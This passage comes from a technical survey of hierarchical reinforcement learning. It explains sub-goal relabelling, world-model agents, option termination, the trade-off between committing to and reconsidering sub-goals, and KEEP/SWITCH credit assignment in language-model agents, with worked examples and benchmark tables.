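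| Candidate sub-goal | Moves by today's worker | Total squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), the original | (2.5, 0), (1.75, −0.25) | 3.375 | −1.69 |
| (2, 1), the move achieved | (1, 0.5), (0.25, 0.25) | 0.375 | −0.19 |
| (3, 1), random | (1.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) | 0.125 | −0.06 |
| (1, 2), random | (0.5, 1), (−0.25, 0.75) | 1.875 | −0.94 |

The sub-goal (3, 1) scores highest, making the recorded actions about five times as likely as the original sub-goal does. It replaces the original in the record, while the task reward and final position stay the same. The move achieved, (2, 1), comes second because the current worker also falls short. Given (3, 1), it would end up at (2.25, 0.75), close to where the robot went, but given (2, 1), it would stop at (1.5, 0.75).

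The real system uses stretches of ten steps and ten candidates: the original sub-goal, the move achieved, and eight random ones near that move. The search is approximate, and a good match may not exist.

Nachum and colleagues first considered a more standard correction, which keeps the original sub-goal and weights each record according to how likely the current worker is to act that way. This is correct on average, but the weights vary too much in practice because each is a product of ten ratios. The weight is 58 if every ratio is 1.5, and 0.001 if every ratio is 0.5.

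The agent still did quite well on the easier tasks without relabelling, but relabelling made a significant difference on Ant Push, where the robot has to shove a block out of its way, and on Ant Fall, where it has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it.

### HAC: learning as if the worker were perfect

Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which Levy and colleagues introduced at about the same time, makes a bolder substitution. Its sub-goals are states to reach. If the manager sets position (5, 0) as the sub-goal and the robot ends up at (2, 1), HAC records (2, 1) as the sub-goal, so the record shows that the worker reached it exactly. The manager can therefore start learning which sequences of positions lead to the goal while the worker still often misses its sub-goals, and later changes to the worker don't make the record false.

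Levy and colleagues explain the method with a toy robot that has five steps to reach each sub-goal on the way to a yellow flag. The manager gets a reward of 0 for a sub-goal that brings the robot to the flag and −1 for any other. The robot misses its sub-goals and never reaches the flag. After the substitution, the records show it moving from s₀ to s₁, from s₁ to s₂ and so on up to s₅, with a reward of −1 each time.

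Those records contain no success, so HAC makes copies that replace the flag with s₅ as the goal. The last step of each copy earns a reward of 0, and the manager learns a route to s₅ that may help it find one to the flag. HAC makes the same kind of copies for the worker. Flat agents already used this technique, which is called hindsight experience replay.

Even with both substitutions, the manager learns nothing about distant sub-goals, because every recorded sub-goal is one that the robot reached within five steps. The manager's network may by chance assign distant sub-goals high values, and the manager would then keep setting sub-goals that the worker can't reach in time. HAC therefore tests a fraction of the sub-goals. During a test, the worker acts without exploration noise, and if it misses the sub-goal, the manager gets a penalty of −5, the negative of the number of steps allowed. HAC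 records this penalty with a discount factor of zero, so that it doesn't depend on where the robot stopped.

The noise has to be off because a random misstep could otherwise make a good sub-goal look unreachable. The agent did much worse when every miss was penalised, including those caused by noise. It also did much worse with no tests. For a sub-goal that a perfect worker could reach but the current worker can't, the manager's estimate ends up between the two values, usually nearer the optimistic one because tests are rare.

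In all of Levy and colleagues' tasks, agents with three levels did better than agents with two, which did better than agents with one. Their two-level agent also beat HIRO on three simulated control tasks. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling, because HIRO also lacks HAC's hindsight copies, which help a lot when rewards are rare. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares the two relabelling methods on a U-shaped maze, where both sped up learning and HIRO's did better.

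### What relabelling leaves out

Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, object to both methods. In the worked example, HIRO uses the old record to teach the manager the value of (3, 1). But the manager chose (5, 0) and may soon choose it again, and the record no longer provides direct evidence about that choice. HAC requires the manager's reward to depend only on where the robot ends up. If one route to the sink earns a reward of 1 and another earns 10, knowing that the robot reached the sink isn't enough to value the sub-goal.

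Liu and Jing's alternative relies on the robot's body responding to a given motor command in the same way throughout training, whichever sub-goal was in force. They therefore learn the value of pursuing a chosen sub-goal for t more steps after a given basic action, and evaluate it at the action the current worker would take. With a commitment length of ten, a record from step 4 updates the value for six remaining steps, using the estimate for five. At the end of the ten steps, the update uses the value of the manager's next choice instead.

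The method still relies mostly on relabelled multi-step returns and gives the new updates a weight of only 5%. On Ant Fall, adding these updates raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. The complete method succeeded in 32.8% of attempts, against 9.6% for the researchers' own version of HIRO. The 95% interval for that difference, over five pairs of runs, was 9 to 39 points. On Ant Push, the complete method succeeded in 14% of attempts and HIRO in none, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

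Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, criticise hindsight at the upper level for a different reason. If the robot sets out for the kitchen, gets stuck in the hall, and hindsight then records the hall as the sub-goal, the manager gets no training signal to stop sending it on trips that end there. The robot may eventually reach the goal, but only after many wasted decisions. HAC's tests give some protection against this, but only for the sub-goals they cover.

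Hwang and colleagues keep missed sub-goals in the record as failures. A missed sub-goal earns zero and ends the episode for the manager's learning, so the manager also loses all later reward. A separate record gives credit for the last waypoint the robot reached. The penalty makes the manager cautious, and it may stop trying places where the worker has failed before. To counter this, they add an exploration policy that heads for rarely visited regions a third of the time. The method also assumes that the builder already knows the goal space, typically a map of positions.

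### Director: practising in a learned model

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents Director, an agent that avoids the stale-data problem without relabelling. Director learns a world model, a network that compresses the camera images so far into 1,024 numbers and predicts how they will change after each basic action. Old experience trains only this model. The manager and worker learn from imagined sequences of 16 steps, which the model generates with their current policies. Every sequence therefore shows what the current worker would do, although the model's predictions may still be wrong.

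A state in Director consists of 1,024 numbers, which would be hard for the manager to choose all at once. Director therefore trains a second network to compress each state into a code of eight symbols, each with eight possible values, which allows about 16.8 million codes. Every eight steps, the manager picks a code and the network decodes it into a full state, which becomes the worker's goal. Without the codes, the agent did surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were rarer.

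The worker's reward compares the sub-goal g with the state s it reaches:

r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m is the larger of the two vectors' lengths

If g is (5, 0) and s is (2, 1), then m = 5 and the reward is 10/25, or 0.4. The reward reaches 1 only when s and g have the same direction and length.

The manager's reward is the task reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus comes from the compressing network's error in reproducing a state, which is small for familiar states and large for new ones. Hafner and colleagues tested where to apply the bonus, using a four-legged robot in a maze that sensed only camera images and the state of its own joints. The agent needed the bonus at the manager's level to learn this task, because a manager that seeks novelty sends the robot to new parts of the maze. Adding the bonus to the worker made things worse, because a worker can find plenty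 of novelty just by moving the legs chaotically. A flat agent with an exploration bonus also moved too chaotically and often flipped the robot over. On ordinary benchmarks with short tasks, no bonus was needed.

Director learned to reach the goal in all four mazes, even though it received a reward only while the robot was touching the goal. The flat agent with the same kind of world model succeeded only in the smallest maze. On ordinary benchmarks, Director did somewhat worse than that flat agent, but giving the worker the task reward as well closed the gap. Vezhnevets and colleagues had found much the same, so hiding the task reward from the worker entirely seems to reduce performance somewhat. However, a worker that also receives the task reward can gain by ignoring a sub-goal, which makes the sub-goals a less reliable guide to what the agent will do.

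### Choosing a goal space

The four systems reward a worker differently for the same near miss. The second row of the table uses the coordinates (5, 0) and (2, 1) as if they were points in each system's own goal space.

| | FeUdal Networks | HIRO | HAC | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sub-goal is | a direction in a learned space | a change in raw coordinates | a state to reach | a discrete code that decodes to a state |
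| Reward for (2, 1) when the sub-goal was (5, 0) | 0.89 | −3.16 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Reachability | some progress is usually possible | may ask for impossible poses | may be far too distant, hence the tests | resembles past states, but may be far away |
| Expressive range | whatever the network has learned to represent | only the listed coordinates | only the listed state variables | full scenes, as about 16.8 million codes |
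| Readability | needs separate analysis | direct | direct | decodes into an image |

Raw coordinates are the easiest to work with when available. The worker has a meaningful target from the first step, and a person can read "five metres to the right" in the log. When Nachum and colleagues replaced the raw coordinates in HIRO with a learned representation, success on all three navigation tasks fell to zero. But their simulator supplied exact positions, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have. HIRO's sub-goals also cover only the robot's own body, so the manager can get a block moved only by sending the robot somewhere that makes it push the block on the way.

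A learned space can include the block, the lighting and the score on the screen, but its quality depends on what the network learned to keep. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) compares two ways of learning such a space from recordings. A representation built from the value function preserved the order of distances well, but the worker succeeded much less often with it than with a representation built for choosing actions. The worker needs to know more than the distance to a goal, because a sink two metres to the left and a cupboard two metres to the right are equally far away but require different movements.

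The best form of worker reward also depends on the goal space. A distance reward did far better than a cosine in HIRO's raw coordinates, but much worse than the cosine-like formula above in Director's learned space. Hafner and colleagues suspect that this is because a distance penalises every mismatch, even in details that don't matter, while their formula lets the manager set those details to zero. Anyone who changes the goal space should therefore test the reward again.

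Sub-goals that are directions in a learned space are the hardest to interpret. Vezhnevets and colleagues did so by searching each game for the later frame that best matched each direction. The matches in *Montezuma's Revenge* included sensible landmarks such as a ladder and a key. Director's sub-goals are easier to inspect because the world model can turn them into images. In *Pong*, the manager's sub-goals showed a higher score. In *Crafter*, a survival game, they showed more wood in the inventory and, at nightfall, a cave to hide in. But the images alone don't show which details matter. In one 3D game, they included wall textures that the worker ignored on its way to the right object. Sub-goals in words, which pretrained models make practical, can leave such details out.

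### Stable sub-goals in current work

The scores from these papers are now mostly of historical interest, and some have proved hard to reproduce. In 2018, HIRO succeeded in 66% of attempts on Ant Fall and 92% on Ant Push. Liu and Jing's version, trained for the same ten million steps, scored 9.6% and 0%. The 2018 figures come from the best policy found during training, but that alone may not explain such a large gap, so it is safer to rerun a baseline than to copy its published score.

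In *S3*, Srivastava and Jerath (2026) got 5.9% and 13.4% from HIRO on the same two tasks after five million steps. Their method, Stable Subgoal Selection, addresses the instability by changing how the manager chooses sub-goals. They argue that a sub-goal should be predictable as well as reachable. If the worker sometimes jams in a narrow doorway but always reaches the nearby junction, the manager should prefer the junction.

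To measure predictability, S3 trains another network alongside the two levels to predict, from a state and a sub-goal, where the robot will be when the stretch ends. The prediction is a mixture of several possible outcomes, and its spread combines the variation within each outcome with the differences between outcomes. If the worker gets through the doorway and ends five metres along 70% of the time, and jams at two metres otherwise, the average is 4.1 metres and the differences between outcomes contribute 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 2.1² = 1.89. With another 0.1 for variation within each outcome, the spread is about 2. At the junction there is only one outcome, and the spread is 0.1. Predicting only the average would have hidden the problem, because the robot almost never stops at 4.1 metres.

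In the authors' pseudocode, the manager's reward for each stretch becomes

task reward − β × (spread of this sub-goal) + β × (spread of the previous one)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Each charge comes back at the next decision, so over a whole episode nearly everything cancels. Srivastava and Jerath use this form, known as potential-based shaping, because in theory it speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The theory requires a discount factor that the pseudocode leaves out, so the guarantee is probably only approximate in practice.

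S3 builds on HRAC, an older method that limits the manager to sub-goals reachable within a set number of steps, so the comparison between these two is the most informative.

| Success rate after 5 million steps (%, ± standard error) | S3 | HRAC | HIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4 ± 5.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5.9 ± 5.9 |
| Ant Push | 18.6 ± 10.7 | 18.0 ± 18.0 | 13.4 ± 10.1 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7 ± 2.4 | 83.2 ± 3.9 | 79.0 ± 6.7 |

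The gain on Ant Fall is large, but Ant Push has no clear winner. HRAC's standard error there equals its mean, which with five runs means that one run succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four never succeeded. On Ant Maze the methods perform about the same, which fits the paper's explanation that predictability matters little when the robot only has to walk. It matters most when a small mistake can't be undone, such as pushing the block into the wrong place.

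S3's penalty pushes the manager in the opposite direction from Director's bonus. The worker's results are usually hard to predict in unfamiliar parts of the maze, so a strong penalty could keep the robot out of the places it needs to explore. The safest sub-goal would be to stand still. Srivastava and Jerath checked for this on Ant Push by sampling where the worker ended up at three points in training. The positions moved closer to the sub-goals and away from the area where a push would permanently block the path, so the manager hadn't simply learned to keep the robot still.

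## Deciding how long to keep a sub-goal

HIRO keeps each sub-goal for ten steps and Director for eight. A fixed interval is easy to build, but the agent can't switch sub-goals early when something changes. If the household robot reaches the sink at step 6 of 10, it has nothing useful to do for the remaining four steps. If someone shuts the kitchen door at step 2, the robot keeps heading for it for eight more steps.

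A learned stopping rule ends the sub-goal based on the current state. It is an option's termination condition β, except that the agent learns it from experience. The manager can also choose the sub-goal again at every step, which lets it respond fastest to surprises. But frequent decisions take a lot of computation if the manager is a language model, and the agent may lose the sustained behaviour that helps it explore.

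### Learning when to stop

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed how to learn the stopping rule from the task reward. The designer specifies only the number of options. The agent learns each option's policy, its stopping rule and the manager's choices together, without sub-goals or intrinsic rewards.

When the agent arrives in a state s′ while following option o, the method compares the value of carrying on, Q(s′, o), with the value of letting the manager choose again, V(s′). The difference is the advantage of carrying on:

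A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

The parameters ϑ of the stopping rule then change by

ϑ ← ϑ − α · (∂β(s′)/∂ϑ) · A(s′, o)

where α sets the size of the change. Suppose the robot is on its way to fetch plates. If carrying on is worth 0.6 and choosing again is worth 0.7, the advantage is −0.1, and the robot becomes more likely to stop in that state. If carrying on is worth 0.8, it becomes less likely to stop there.

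Bacon and colleagues tested this in the four-room grid. The agent learned about as fast as flat agents at first, but recovered faster than they did when the goal moved after 1,000 episodes. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had marked these as useful. With eight options, it also beat DQN, a well-known flat agent, on three of four Atari games.

However, Bacon and colleagues found that options tend to shrink during training. The formula may explain this. If the manager always picks the best option, V(s′) equals the highest Q(s′, o), so the advantage is always zero or negative. The update can then make stopping more likely but never less likely, and any error that makes another option look slightly better also makes stopping more likely. In theory, shrinking doesn't hurt performance, because single actions are enough to solve any MDP, but an agent whose options all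 last one step works like a flat agent and gains nothing from its extra parts.

"The Option-Critic Architecture" made agents keep their options for longer in Atari games by adding 0.01 to the advantage, which is the value of continuing the current option minus the value of the best option. If continuing is worth 0.695 and the best option is worth 0.7, the advantage changes from −0.005 to +0.005, and the agent becomes more likely to continue. The right margin depends on the scale of the rewards, since 0.01 is 1% of a value of 1 but only 0.01% of a value of 100.

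Too large a margin can cause the opposite problem. All the options learn from the same task reward, so one of them can learn the whole task. If its value always stays within the margin of the best option's value, it learns to continue until the episode ends. *Attention Option-Critic*, a later paper on learning options, describes both problems, with either one option running throughout or the agent repeatedly stopping and switching options.

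In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) answer the question of what makes an option good with a deliberation cost, which penalizes the agent for making decisions. Longer options require fewer decisions, so this gives the agent a reason to use them that the task reward alone doesn't provide.

### What commitment costs

Sutton and colleagues had already noted that an agent can do better by interrupting an option when a better one becomes available. An agent that commits to a sub-goal can lose reward by continuing with it after a surprise has made another one better. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, add that training for commitment can also lose reward, because the agent's manager learns a plan suited to an agent that never reconsiders.

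One example is a grid with an obstacle in the middle and a corridor on either side. The agent starts on the bottom edge, one cell from the right-hand corner, and has to reach the top left corner. Each step earns a reward of −1. The left route takes 12 steps and the right route takes 14. The manager must choose a sub-goal exactly five moves away, and the worker takes the shortest path to it.

When the agent enters the bottom left corner, it has a 50% chance of being moved two cells up the corridor. When it enters the bottom right corner, it has a 50% chance of being moved all the way to the top.

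- If the manager trains for commitment and acts with it, it goes left, and its first sub-goal is the cell just above the corner. A free ride takes the agent one cell too far, so the worker walks back down. The trip takes 12 steps either way, for a return of −12.
- If the same manager chooses afresh at every step, it continues upwards after a free ride. The trip then takes 10 steps half the time and 12 otherwise, for an average return of −11.
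- If the manager trains for fresh choices and makes them, it goes right. It reaches the corner in one step, then steps off and back on until it gets a free ride. Each retry takes two steps, and it needs one on average. The top edge takes five more steps, so the average return is −(1 + 2 + 5) = −8.

| Average return | Acts with commitment | Chooses afresh at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Manager trained for commitment | −12 | −11 |
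| Manager trained for fresh choices | −14 | −8 |

The total loss from commitment is 4, the difference between −8 and −12. Training for commitment accounts for 3 of it and acting with commitment for 1. Changing only the training gives −14, which is worse than −12, because a committed agent that goes right and gets a free ride has to walk back down to its sub-goal and gains nothing from the ride.

To step back onto the right-hand corner, the best agent's manager sets a sub-goal near the opposite corner, then drops it one step later. The sub-goal serves only to produce a single downward move, so a reader could learn little about where the agent was going from a log of its sub-goals.

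Liu and Jing prove that the four returns always fall in this order, allowing for ties, under these conditions:

- The environment is an MDP.
- Rewards are bounded, and in every state the task has at least some fixed chance of ending. (The grid example doesn't meet this last condition, so they calculate its returns directly.)
- Only the manager's policy and the timing of its decisions vary. The available sub-goals and the worker's policy stay fixed.
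- The manager's policy is optimal for the kind of acting it trained for.
- The hierarchy has only two levels or, if it has more, every choice open to a lower level is also open to the level above.

Liu and Jing give a counterexample with more levels in which the last condition fails and reconsidering lowers the return. The theorem also assumes that decisions take no time or compute, so it doesn't cover a manager that is slow or needs a lot of compute.

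### Committing in training, reconsidering in use

Liu and Jing found that option-critic worked badly when the agent kept choosing its sub-goal afresh from the start of training. Constant interruptions give the worker only fragments of experience with each sub-goal, followed by actions that served a different one. The agent also loses the long stretches of behaviour that help it explore.

They therefore separate how the agent collects experience, what it learns to value and how it finally acts. In their simplest change, the agent trains as usual but chooses afresh once training is over. In a more ambitious version, it still collects experience with commitment, but the manager learns values for fresh choices:

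Q(s, o) ← r + γ max Q(s′, o′)

The arrow means that the estimate moves towards the value on the right. The SMDP rule updates the estimate only when the option ends, but this rule assumes that the manager can choose again after a single step.

The table shows the average number of steps to the goal in the four-room grid. A valid move had a one-in-three chance of triggering a random event, either a slip to a neighbouring cell or a jump to any free cell. (The jumping version also had some slips.)

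| Steps to goal (lower is better) | Trained for and acts with commitment | Same agent, choosing afresh | Trained for fresh choices, choosing afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slips, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Jumps, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Jumps, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

In all four rows, as in the worked example, changing the training saved more steps than changing how the agent acted. But the agents were only partly trained, so these differences don't measure the theorem's losses exactly. The ordinary agent's results also varied widely between runs with slips and four options.

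Reconsidering a sub-goal seems to help more when surprises are more frequent. Liu and Jing let trained HAC agents reconsider their sub-goals in a four-legged robot reaching task with random events, and success rose from 49.1% to 72.1%. In three other robot tasks, it rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points. This change needs no retraining, so anyone with a trained hierarchical agent can easily test it.

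### KEEP or SWITCH in language-model agents

A language-model agent can write its sub-goals in words, so it doesn't need a fixed list of options. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to act as both manager and worker. At every turn, the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then a sub-goal, then an action. It copies the old sub-goal after KEEP and writes a new one after SWITCH. For the task of cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet, the sub-goals might be to find the cup, wash it and put it away.

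If the agent fails, any of the three decisions could be to blame. HiPER therefore learns two value estimates. V_high(s) is the expected return if the agent writes a new sub-goal now, and V_low(s, g) is the expected return if it acts under sub-goal g. From these it calculates separate credit for each decision:

- The action gets credit for improving the agent's prospects under the current sub-goal. At the last action before a switch, the calculation uses V_high for the next state, which links the two levels.
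- The sub-goal gets credit for the whole stretch it governs. In the simplest version, this is the reward collected during the stretch, plus the discounted V_high at the end, minus V_high at the start.
- The choice between KEEP and SWITCH gets the credit (q − β) × [V_high(s) − V_low(s, g)], where g is the old sub-goal, q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and β is the probability the model gave to SWITCH.

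Suppose the agent has found the cup, but its sub-goal is still to find one. Writing a new sub-goal is worth 0.8, carrying on is worth 0.5, and the model gives SWITCH a probability of 0.4. SWITCH gets 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.18, and KEEP gets −0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = −0.12. This resembles the comparison in option-critic, but V_high, the value of writing a new sub-goal, is an average over the sub-goals the model might write, not the value of the best one. A new sub-goal can therefore be worth less than the old one, so the rule doesn't always favour switching.

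Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a text-only household simulator, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They compared it with methods that treat each turn as a separate decision, including PPO, GRPO and GiGPO. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method with a learned value function, GRPO scores each attempt against others at the same task, and GiGPO adds credit for individual steps. With Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO, 85.4% for GRPO and 82.8% for PPO. On WebShop, HiPER scored 83.3% and GiGPO 75.2%.

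Part of this gain comes from the output format. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, PPO rose from 68.2% to 81.3% when the agent had to write KEEP or SWITCH and a sub-goal at every turn. HiPER, which builds on PPO, reached 95.3%, so separate credit seems to add about 14 points. GiGPO with the same format reached 91.1%, about 4 points lower. The format didn't help GRPO, and it made the untrained model worse. These figures are averages over three runs.

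### Putting a price on bad timing

Peng and colleagues reported that HiPER's switching rose early in training and then settled, without the agent switching every turn or ceasing to switch. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the released code on a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and found that switching was less stable. At the end of training on ALFWorld, the agent replaced a sub-goal it had kept for only one turn on 55.3% of all turns.

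HiPER's credit for switching depends on estimated return and takes no account of how long the agent has had its sub-goal. If a new sub-goal seems about as good as the old one, little discourages the agent from rewriting it. A deliberation cost would discourage this, but Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues point out that a cost on stopping alone can favour options that never end. Their method, STAC, therefore has two penalties:

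- SWITCH costs 0.1 if the current sub-goal has lasted only one turn.
- KEEP costs 0.1 if the current sub-goal has lasted eight turns or more.

STAC rescales the credit for KEEP or SWITCH to a standard deviation of about 1, then subtracts these penalties. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the credit for an early switch from 0.05 to −0.05, so the agent learns to avoid that switch. A clearly useful switch with a credit of 0.8 still has 0.7, so the agent still learns to make it. The penalties don't change the task reward, the value estimates, or the credit for sub-goals and actions.

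The eight-turn threshold is a rule of thumb. Episodes last at most 50 turns, and successful ALFWorld episodes had 5.61 sub-goals on average, which leaves about nine turns for each. The same calculation gives about 14 turns when the task is to examine an object under a lamp, but only six when it is to move two objects. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues didn't test other thresholds.

With STAC, the share of ALFWorld turns with premature switching fell from 0.553 to 0.073, and the average sub-goal lasted 4.02 turns instead of 1.70. The share of turns on which the agent kept a sub-goal past the eight-turn threshold also fell, from 0.147 to 0.098. These changes show that the penalties work as intended, and the rise in success from 83.3% to 91.4% is evidence that they help with the task.

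| Success at best checkpoint (%) | GRPO | GiGPO | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-0.6B | 37.5 | 59.1 | 83.3 | 91.4 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-0.6B | 44.7 | 51.3 | 61.4 | 69.3 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 | 12.5 | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 17.6 |

Each figure is an average over only three random seeds, and the 95% interval for the 8.1-point gain on ALFWorld runs from about 0 to 16 points. The models are also very small, with roughly 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. The gain on a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 3.9 points, so it isn't clear how much larger models would benefit.

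Most of the gain seems to come from the penalty on early switching. Used alone, it gave 89.2% success on ALFWorld, compared with 84.1% for the penalty on staying too long, though three seeds are too few to distinguish these versions reliably. Raising the penalties from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced premature switching further, to 0.022, but success dropped to 87.5%. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues chose 0.1 using the same ALFWorld validation scores, which may slightly inflate that result. They also didn't test a simple ban on switching after one turn, which might work just as well.

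*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the model judge after each action whether its sub-goal is complete, instead of using a turn count. The model reasons about its progress, then answers yes or no. After a yes, the system condenses the sub-goal's history into a short record, and the model writes the next sub-goal. This keeps the context short, but a wrong "yes" could remove details the agent still needs.

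### Reconsidering without constantly switching

Liu and Jing recommend choosing the sub-goal again at every step once training is over, while STAC penalises frequent switching during training. The two approaches are more compatible than they seem, because an agent can reconsider a sub-goal without changing it. A STAC agent already makes a decision at every turn and can answer KEEP. Its early penalty applies only when it changes a sub-goal after one turn.

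Both papers also encourage some persistence during training. Liu and Jing commit to each sub-goal while collecting experience so that the worker can practise it in full, and STAC discourages sub-goals that last only one turn. Liu and Jing's argument for choosing afresh after training assumes an optimal manager and a worker that no longer changes. A small language model partway through training meets neither condition. Its value estimates are noisy, so it may switch sub-goals because of an error rather than a real change in the situation. One network also makes all three decisions, so an update to one can affect the others.

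It is still unclear whether trained language-model agents do better with a learned rule for keeping sub-goals or with a new sub-goal at every turn. Liu and Jing's experiments don't include such agents, and Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues evaluate STAC with its learned KEEP-or-SWITCH rule in place. A builder can test this by running the same trained agent both ways. If it does worse with a new sub-goal at every turn, the manager's choices probably aren't good enough yet for constant replacement, and the learned rule should stay.

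### Signs of failure to watch

Success rates can hide a broken hierarchy. One of the HiPER runs on ALFWorld ended with only 1.6% of its outputs in a valid format, so the system could rarely read its choice between KEEP and SWITCH. Its success rate was still 81.2%. A builder should therefore track several other measures during training:

- The switch rate is the share of turns on which the agent changes its sub-goal. A rate near 1 means that it is close to a flat agent, and a rate near 0 means that it hardly ever replans. The three STAC runs on ALFWorld ended between 0.14 and 0.27.
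- Segment length is the number of turns for which a sub-goal lasts. The average can mislead, because nine one-turn sub-goals and one that lasts 31 turns average four turns, about the same as STAC. It is better to plot the whole distribution. Under STAC, the share of one-turn segments on ALFWorld fell from 55% early in training to 27% at the end.
- A stale sub-goal is one that the agent keeps after it has finished it or after it has stopped being useful. A turn limit catches some of these but also flags sub-goals that simply take a long time. Diao and colleagues penalise an agent that repeats an action under the same sub-goal and gets the same observation, which is more direct evidence that it is stuck.
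- With a fixed set of options, the share of time spent in each one shows whether a single option has taken over.
- The share of valid outputs shows whether the other figures mean anything. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues leave unreadable decisions out of their switching statistics and report them separately.

These measures cover only timing. An agent can keep every sub-goal for a sensible four turns and still choose sub-goals that don't fit together. Detecting that problem requires other measures.

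## Finding sub-goals when the reward says little

Until the household robot first loads the dishwasher, its manager can't learn from the task reward which sub-goals are useful, so it needs another rule for choosing them. Researchers have tried four main rules: head for places that connect parts of the environment, learn behaviours that are easy to tell apart, practise goals the agent reaches only some of the time, and practise goals where its success rate is changing.

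### Doorways and other bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a state, or a small group of states, that the agent must pass through to reach a larger region. Standing in a doorway is one, and so is holding the key to a locked door. An agent that can reliably get to a doorway can explore the far side even by moving at random. The doorway also stays useful when the task changes, because it is a bottleneck due to the layout of the environment and not the reward.

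McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, searched for states that are common in successful attempts and rare in failed ones. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, the agent has to solve the task several times before this search can begin. The method can speed up later learning, but it can't help a robot load the dishwasher for the first time.

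Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without successes. They define the novelty of a state as 1/√n, where n is the number of recent visits, and reset the counts at the start of each episode. They then compare the places the agent reached just after a state with the places it came from:

relative novelty = √(average visits to the states before ÷ average visits to the states after)

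The state being scored counts as one of the later states. Suppose the robot has visited each spot in the kitchen about nine times, and then rolls through the door into a hall it hasn't yet entered. The doorway's relative novelty is √(9/1) = 3. A spot in the middle of the kitchen, with familiar places before and after it, scores about 1.

An ordinary state can get a high score by chance, so the agent needs evidence from many visits. Şimşek and Barto ran random walks in a grid of two rooms, comparing the seven steps before each visit with the seven after. The score exceeded 2 on 7.1% of visits to the doorway and 0.56% of visits elsewhere. They assumed 100 ordinary states for every doorway and treated a false sub-goal as 100 times as bad as a missed one, because a false one keeps drawing the agent to a useless place. Their rule then accepts a state as a sub-goal if the share of high scores among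 its n visits exceeds about 0.026 + 3.5/n. After 100 visits, that takes seven high scores, which is about the average for the doorway, while an ordinary state averages fewer than one.

The agent then learns an option for reaching the new sub-goal. In the two-room grid, it picked out the doorway in 25 of 30 runs, and 96% of its sub-goals were within two steps of the doorway. The method also works when the bottleneck isn't a place. In a simulated taxi task, 78% of the sub-goals involved reaching or picking up the passenger.

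The results were less tidy in a grid of six rooms, where only 30% of the sub-goals were doorways and another 24% were one step from a doorway. The agent still learned much faster than one without options. Şimşek and Barto didn't compare it with an agent that had randomly placed sub-goals, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from finding doorways. They also set the parameters by hand. The method needs separate states that it can count, which is a problem for a robot with a camera because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice.

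### Directions through the state graph

An agent can benefit from crossing an open room in a straight line, even though the room has no bottlenecks. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) introduces eigenoptions, which are behaviours of this kind derived from a graph with one node for each state and a link wherever a single action leads from one state to another.

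The calculation starts from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. Here A records which states are linked, and D records how many links each state has. For a corridor of three cells,

L = [1 −1 0; −1 2 −1; 0 −1 1]

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one for each state, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by L. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. This corridor has three eigenvectors:

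- (1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 0, is the same everywhere and gives no direction.
- (−1, 0, 1), with eigenvalue 1, rises steadily from one end to the other.
- (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalue 3, falls to the middle and rises again.

Each eigenvector e gives the worker an intrinsic reward for moving from state s to state s′:

r = e(s′) − e(s)

With (−1, 0, 1), every step to the right earns 1, so the worker learns to walk to the right-hand end. The option stops there because no further move can earn anything. Reversing the signs sends the worker to the left-hand end. Small eigenvalues give long journeys and larger ones give shorter trips, so the agent gets options of several lengths. (The experiments use a rescaled form of L, but the idea is the same.)

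In the four-room grid, the first eigenoptions lead into individual rooms, and only the fifth ends at a doorway. Machado and colleagues measured how well options help exploration by the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one randomly chosen state to another. Options that lead only to doorways raised this average because the agent seldom made enough single moves in a row to get anywhere else, as happened with Jong and colleagues' doorway options. Şimşek and Barto's options may have avoided the problem because each could start only from states the agent had visited shortly before reaching the sub-goal.

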